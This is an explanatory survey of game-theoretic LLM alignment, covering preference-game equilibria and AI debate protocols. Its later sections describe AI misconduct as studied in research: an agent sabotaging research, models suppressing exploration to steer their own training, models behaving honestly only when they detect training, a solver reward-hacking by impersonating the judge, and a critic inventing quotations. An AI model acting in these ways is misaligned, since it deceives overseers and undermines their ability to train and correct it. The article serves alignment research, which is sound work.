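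Cycles can still exist in a large population of consistent people. If a third of them rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of these three majorities, so if everyone were consistent, the three probabilities could add up to at most 2. In the earlier example they add up to 2.1, so at least a tenth of the people must have circular preferences themselves.

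When there is no Condorcet winner, a designer may still want to avoid answers that majorities reject. The Smith set is the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside the group. A method is Smith consistent if its policy uses only answers from this set, and Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium has this property. The equilibrium can leave out some answers in the set. In one of their examples, four answers form a cycle, but the only equilibrium uses just three of them.

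Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how much these results depend on the exact payoffs. They replace each preference probability t with a function Ψ(t). The equilibrium policy always gives the Condorcet winner, when there is one, if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2 and less than Ψ(1/2) for every t below it. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, Smith consistency also requires

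Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2).

An inaccurate preference model distorts the payoffs in a similar way. The policy will still find a Condorcet winner if the model correctly predicts which answer in each pair the majority prefers and assigns a probability of exactly 1/2 when the two answers are identical. For Smith consistency, the model's estimates of P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) must also add up to 1. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use do not guarantee this.

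Errors that reverse a majority are more serious. If the preference model estimates P(A ≻ B) in the cycle as 0.45 instead of 0.6, B seems to beat both other answers. The policy then always answers B, although people prefer A to B 60% of the time.

### Minorities

If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer, so the other 49% never get the one they prefer. A preference-matching policy would instead give the two answers 51% and 49% of the time. With more than two answers, under the Bradley–Terry model, it would give each answer y with probability proportional to exp r(y), where r(y) is the answer's reward.

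Shi and colleagues prove that no game of this kind achieves preference matching in general if its payoffs depend smoothly, and only, on how people compare the two answers. Payoffs that also depend on the number of possible answers can work, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown. A modified form of RLHF does achieve matching under the Bradley–Terry model, so the impossibility comes from the game formulation.

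Matching can be better for questions of taste, because it serves people whose preferences the equilibrium doesn't reflect. But for the factual question where 60% of judges recognise the right answer, matching would give the wrong answer 40% of the time, while the equilibrium never would.

Another way to serve minorities is to show each user several answers and let them choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, show that this can fail when the answers are sampled from the equilibrium policy. In the 51% example, all the samples are the same, so people who prefer the other answer gain nothing from seeing more of them.

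For a policy that shows users k answers, Cai and Zheng propose a game with k + 1 players, in which each player tries to maximize the probability that a user prefers its answer to all the others. In a symmetric equilibrium, each player wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1), and no player can raise that probability by switching policies. A user who sees k answers from the equilibrium policy therefore finds one at least as good as any rival policy's single answer with probability at least k/(k + 1). No method can guarantee a higher probability in general.

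In the 51% example with k = 2, a player whose answer duplicates another's earns nothing, so the equilibrium policy gives the majority answer only 50.5% of the time. The better of two samples from this policy, compared with either fixed answer, is at least as good for 87.5% of users on average. With two samples from the original game's equilibrium policy, that share is only 51% against the minority answer.

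The new game is harder to solve because it has at least three players when k is above 1, and there is no general proof that self-play converges to its equilibrium. No-regret self-play approaches the k/(k + 1) guarantee, but the developer has to store past policies and pick one at random for each prompt.

### Why training can converge

No-regret self-play reaches an equilibrium of the original two-player game only on average. Storing many language models is expensive, so researchers want last-iterate convergence. They get it by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the model before this stage of training. Each player then maximises

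P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero only if they are the same.

Munos and colleagues prove that the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. The penalty also gives the game global variational stability, the condition that Etesami had to assume. Without the penalty, the cycle fails this condition, as does the game with payoff xy.

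The penalty also changes the equilibrium, so that π(y) is proportional to μ(y) exp[P(y ≻ π)/τ]. Suppose 80% of people prefer one of two answers, but the reference policy gives that answer only 1% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium gives it about 17% of the time. A policy that always gave the preferred answer would win about 75% of comparisons against this equilibrium, so the guarantee of the original game no longer holds.

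Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, first mixes the current policy with the reference. It then raises the probability of answers that people prefer to the mixture's answers. For policies stored as a table, with exact preference probabilities, the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium after T steps is at most

8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

With τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps.

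Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, aim for the equilibrium of the original game. Their method, MPO, works in two stages:

1. It keeps the reference fixed and approaches the regularised equilibrium. The theorem shrinks the divergence by a factor of 1 + ητ per step, for a small enough learning rate η. If both are 0.1, a tenfold reduction takes about 230 steps.
2. It makes the policy it has reached the new reference, and repeats the first stage.

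In the cycle, with τ = 0.1 and a reference that gives all three answers equally often, the first regularised equilibrium gives A, B and C about 24%, 48% and 28% of the time. The original equilibrium's divergence from the reference falls from 0.087 to 0.042 after one replacement, and to about 0.020 after two. Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but their main theorem gives no rate for this second stage. In practice nobody knows when the first stage has finished, so MPO replaces the reference after a set number of steps.

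These proofs treat a policy as a list of probabilities that training can adjust directly. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) instead analyses policies defined by parameters, as in a neural network. It first studies plain self-play, in which one model generates two answers to a prompt and learns from a comparison between them, and proves last-iterate convergence if the penalty is strong enough. The proof fails with a weak penalty because each update also changes the opponent, which changes the best response.

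Their solution keeps the original reference fixed and adds a second penalty, for moving away from a recent version of the policy. The original penalty then no longer needs to be strong, but the method converges only to the regularised equilibrium. In the general case with many prompts, halving the error takes about 16 times as many comparisons.

The proof still needs a form of gradient domination, a property that rules out poor local optima. Tiapkin and colleagues verify their assumptions for tables of probabilities and for a restricted class of parametrised policies, where an approximation error may remain. That class is not known to include large language models. Nash Prox, the version they run on language models, also replaces the theorem's separate stages with a running average of the network's weights.

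### Results on language models

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text against different opponents, and used a larger model, PaLM 2, to judge the summaries.

| Opponent during training | Wins against the starting model | Wins against an RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| The current policy | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| A mixture with a weight of 0.125 on the starting model | 98.2% | 59.8% |

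The model trained only to beat the starting model was the worst of the three even at beating it. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with RLHF is not a fair test, because the two approaches learned from different models of human preferences and the researchers did not tune the settings carefully.

MPO's largest gains were in safety. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for three rounds and scored its answers with a separate model that gives safer answers lower scores. On one set of prompts, the average score fell from 6.37 to −11.38, compared with −4.18 after training on the same number of prompts without self-play. GPT-4o preferred the final model's answers in 79.5% of cases and the starting model's in 9.6%. The effect on general ability was small. Four rounds raised Llama-3-8B's average on six benchmarks from 33.16 to 33.95.

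A version of MPO that puts the penalty into the reward is equivalent in theory, but after three rounds it reached only −4.81. It also used a penalty coefficient a tenth as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the penalty.

Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with Nash Prox and used a larger Gemma model to judge the results. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons with the starting model, 56.3% with online IPO (plain self-play), and 53.4% with online DPO (which relies on the Bradley–Terry model). The margin of error for the last two win rates was 1.7 percentage points.

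As in other games, beating a few trained policies is weak evidence that a policy is at equilibrium. Win rates also don't closely track how well a method solves the game. Online DPO diverged in Tiapkin and colleagues' small synthetic game, where they could measure the distance from equilibrium, yet it beat online IPO in 52.8% of the language-model comparisons.

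## Training by debate and the proof it would need

If a confident wrong answer persuades most judges, training on their preferences teaches a model to give that answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to make such answers lose, by giving the judge an expert critic. One AI system answers a question, a second argues that the answer is wrong, and a human judge, or a model that imitates one, picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

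*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One system submits a large code change, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. They trace the function until they reach one small fact they disagree about, such as which version of a library the company runs. The judge can check that fact without understanding the rest of the code.

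Formally, a debate is a zero-sum game. The designer draws a question x from a distribution μ, system A answers yes or no, and A and B exchange messages. A verifier, which can consult human judgement, then gives A a reward between −1 and 1 and gives B the negative of that reward. The protocol succeeds if A answers almost all questions from μ correctly in every equilibrium. Such a protocol has no equilibrium selection problem, but training still has to reach an equilibrium.

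### Flaws that nobody can find

Irving and colleagues analysed debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose A's answer rests on a computation of a billion steps. A states the result at the halfway point, B says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half. After 30 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. If A's answer is wrong, B can always narrow the error down to a single step. If the answer is right, A can state the true result in every round, and B has no error to point to.

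Each extra round doubles the length of the computation that a debate can cover. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) states that debaters with unlimited computing power can settle any question in the class NEXP for a judge limited to polynomial time. NEXP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that take at most exponential time to check. The result requires cross-examination, which penalises a debater for inconsistent claims. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the judge needs to inspect only a few bits of the transcript, even for complex tasks.

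Real debaters have limited computing power, so B may know that an argument contains an error and still be unable to find it. Suppose A claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test to learn that the number has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. A splits the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. To refute A, B has to pick an interval that does contain one, but B can only guess which.

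Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit this example to Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. An obfuscated argument is a false one whose flaw neither debater can find. If each of six rounds has ten subclaims, only one of them false, B will find the flaw by guessing once in a million debates. A dishonest A would then win almost every time, so the proof for unlimited debaters shows little about what training would reward. The problem also came up in experiments with human debaters.

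An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could check. For the code change, A would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, so debate would no longer save much of the effort that made it attractive.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change B's task. A, the prover, still splits its claim into subclaims, but B, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. A must then find a mistake in B's probabilities. Each round works as follows:

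1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability p for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover lists q subclaims whose answers would settle the current claim.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over those answers. The protocol draws one set of answers from it and works out whether they make the current claim true (m = 1) or false (m = 0).
4. The prover receives s · c · (m − p), and the estimator receives the negative. Here s is the stake, and c is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right".
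5. The prover picks one subclaim to debate in the next round.

In the last round, human judgement replaces m. Suppose the estimator gave the current claim a probability of 90%, but its new probabilities for the subclaims imply a probability of only 60%. A prover that said "too high" gains 0.3s on average, and one that said "too low" loses 0.3s.

At the start, the protocol also draws an answer to the original question using the estimator's first probability, and gives the prover a small reward if the draw matches the prover's answer.

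Obfuscation no longer helps the prover. In the prime-number example, the estimator can assign zero probability to the number being prime and an equal probability to each of ten intervals containing the factor, so each subclaim gets a probability of 90%. The prover can't find the factor either, so whichever subclaim it picks is true about 90% of the time, and it gains nothing on average by calling the estimate too high or too low. It also gets no reward at the start.

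The soundness theorem extends this to every prover. Against any prover strategy, some estimator of limited size holds the prover's average payoff to at most

P(prover is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where d is the number of levels of subclaims, ρ is a measure of stability, and η is an error that a larger estimator can make smaller. This estimator doesn't need to know the truth. It only needs probabilities that the prover can't tell apart from the truth.

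By the completeness theorem, an honest prover receives an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, however powerful the estimator is. A prover that is right on only 80% of questions receives at most 0.8 times that amount, plus η, so the honest prover receives more if η is small enough.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 10, because ten 1% chances of error can add up to 10%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with evidence from many studies. If two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

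Stability prevents a dishonest estimator from defending a large error about the main claim with only tiny errors about many subclaims. To defend an error of ε, the estimator must be wrong by at least ε/ρ about some subclaim. An honest prover picks the subclaim with the largest error, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so delay doesn't reduce the estimator's expected loss. A human judges the last round.

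If an argument is unstable, the prover loses even when the argument is correct. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because soundness doesn't require stability. Many mathematical proofs would fail this way, since one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a proof checker instead.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which can depend on how other subclaims turn out. The July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability, as in the definition above. Coauthors Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

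Under the corrected theorem, the protocol saves work only when ρ is well below q, as it can be when a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence. With 12 studies and five levels, training needs on the order of 4⁵ ≈ 1,000 debates to get a useful signal, compared with 12⁵ ≈ 250,000 if the critic has to guess where the flaw is. But the bound on the estimator's size grows as 2^(3q), a factor of about 69 billion for 12 subclaims. A much smaller trained network might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

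### Why the prover moves first

The equilibrium in this theory is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower best responds. The prover leads because the soundness proof constructs the estimator for a given prover from that prover's own answers. If the estimator committed first, the prover could search for questions on which that estimator is wrong. Going first does not disadvantage an honest prover, since its strategy works against every estimator. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover trains against an estimator close to a best response.

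They prove that in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. But with ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy only if the players are within about 0.0000024 of optimal play, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. It also requires that the prover's knowledge of the subclaims and the stability of its argument each fail on no more than about 2.4 questions in a million.

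A designer can in principle tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has worked, because the payoff falls below a known threshold if the prover lacks stable, answerable arguments. But this check assumes a well-trained estimator, since a weak one would also leave the prover with a high payoff.

### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The developer has to show that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, that answers at that equilibrium are mostly correct, that they stay mostly correct in deployment, and that the remaining errors can't cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues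 had prover-estimator debate in mind, and do not think current techniques can support a strong version of this safety case.

They split the claim about global equilibrium into three claims. Models of realistic size must be able to play such an equilibrium, training must have reached a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium must also be an approximate global one.

To show that suitable models exist, they ask for a proof that the estimator needs only polynomially more computation than the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem of this type, but their construction improves the estimator by comparing it with the true answers at every step. They point out that nobody can run this procedure, since finding the true answers would take exponential computation. A good estimator therefore exists, but there may be no practical way to find it through training.

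The evidence for a local equilibrium is that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable. Both are weak evidence in self-play, where a steady win rate can mean either that neither player is improving or that both are improving at the same speed.

For the step from local to global, Buhl and colleagues note that equilibria of tabular Stackelberg games can be computed in linear time, but they acknowledge that debate isn't tabular. They add that a model may have learned things from experience that it can't easily turn into a step-by-step argument, which would slow training. Learning theory has begun to address games too large for a table. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Xinyi Chen and others on efficient learning in games inspired by debate, where the number of strategies is exponential but judging any two against each other is easy. Buhl and colleagues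 still leave the link between debate protocols and realistic training methods to future research.

They also have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck at a poor local optimum. They treat exploration hacking as the main threat instead, and describe that choice as mostly a hunch.

An equilibrium can be no better than the judgements that define its payoffs. Random mistakes by judges average out during training, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones. In prover-estimator debate, a prover can also use one word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last step might miss this. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest things to secure.

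Recent evidence supports that worry. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for and against claims about little-known technologies. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Advice from a single AI that argued for one side didn't help. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%. Results were mixed for AI judges, which training would need in large numbers. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

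### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, define exploration hacking as a model strategically altering its exploration during training to influence the result. In debate, a critic might know a winning counterargument but never use it, to keep people from learning of it.

Jang and colleagues' formal definition requires that, on some share of the training questions, the model almost never produces the behaviour the developer wants but is able to produce it. The model shows this ability if, for example, a slightly different prompt brings the behaviour out. Some common training methods sample several answers to a question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If the model gives the same answer every time, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing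 from them.

Many convergence proofs require random exploration, but random exploration would almost never produce a long counterargument that the model avoids. Suppose training replaces 1% of a model's tokens with random ones from a vocabulary of 50,000. If the model completely avoids a certain 20-token counterargument, the counterargument appears with a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁴. In practice, language models explore mostly by sampling from their own probabilities, so the model that might hold back a counterargument also controls what it is trained on.

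The reward curve may not show that a model is avoiding good answers. A model that avoids all of them produces a flat curve, which could look like a failed run. But a model can also earn high rewards with answers it prefers, and avoid only the equally good ones the developer wanted. Jang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to hold back could resist later reinforcement learning, and that current frontier models sometimes reason about suppressing exploration when they know enough about their training.

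Buhl and colleagues therefore want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't forgoing substantial reward. They don't know how to get this guarantee, but one of their ideas is to test exploitability in the usual way, by freezing the prover and training the estimator against it. This test is unreliable if the estimator is also forgoing reward. Another idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and use the best to estimate how much reward a model should be able to find.

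### Errors in deployment

A good equilibrium in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. The theorem limits the average error over questions from μ, and the questions in deployment may come from a different distribution. Even on questions from μ, a model with a 1% error rate could be wrong about every question of a type that makes up 1% of them. A model could also detect when it is being trained and answer honestly only then.

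Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the model during deployment. Debates evaluate every answer and action, and the developer updates the model after every k decisions. If the training objective is perfect and no single decision can lose more than L, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows at most in proportion to Lk√T. The bound on the average loss per decision therefore shrinks over time, but it is useful only if Lk is small. Where one bad decision could be catastrophic, this method may not prevent the harm, because the update comes only afterwards.

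The setting therefore limits the damage a few errors can do. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a research paper. A version of the model trained as a checker then debates the paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. Afterwards the developer resets the data centre so errors can't build up from one run to the next.

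Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if a hostile agent had chosen it. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad, that makes 100 bad actions, so the safety case needs evidence that sabotage would take many more. They accept that the argument fails in high-stakes settings and could also fail if the agent interferes with the resets or separate runs coordinate.

### Experiments that train debaters

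*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. Its debaters answered questions about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages they quoted.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) describes a test closer to real training. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy wrote a solution and another wrote a critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged eight times whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of these votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. The researchers used the correct answers to measure accuracy but not to train the model.

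Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
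|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without correct answers to compare against, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that gets worse with further training is risky. The results pool four debate runs with different settings and three runs without a critic.

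To see whether training had settled, the researchers matched solvers and critics from slightly earlier and later stages. Both players improved at first, and after about 40% of training the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycles. This is better evidence than a steady win rate in self-play, although all the opponents came from nearby stages of the same run.

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack nearly all of them because its reward depended only on the judge rejecting the solution. In early experiments without a word limit, long critiques persuaded the judge to reject almost everything. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them.

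A weaker judge made these problems worse. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the critic began to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level the stronger judge had reached with a single critique.

They also trained a critic with access to the correct answers, and rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. This critic improved only slowly, although a similar one learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well. The judge may have been too noisy or too hard to sway, but the result matters for debate, which relies on truth being easier to defend than falsehood.

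It is still unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed that loss. Selecting the most damaging critiques brought no clear further benefit. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone. Their solver had many training steps to learn the fixed critic's weaknesses, whereas Arcadia's method only chose among a limited number of samples.

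The critic also has to know something that the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate without any training and found that it improved a weak judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and tasks. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

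Kenton and colleagues' protocol has no recursion and no probabilities for subclaims, so their results don't test the prover-estimator theorem. They also expect a judge to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on questions that, unlike those in mathematics, have no clear right answer.
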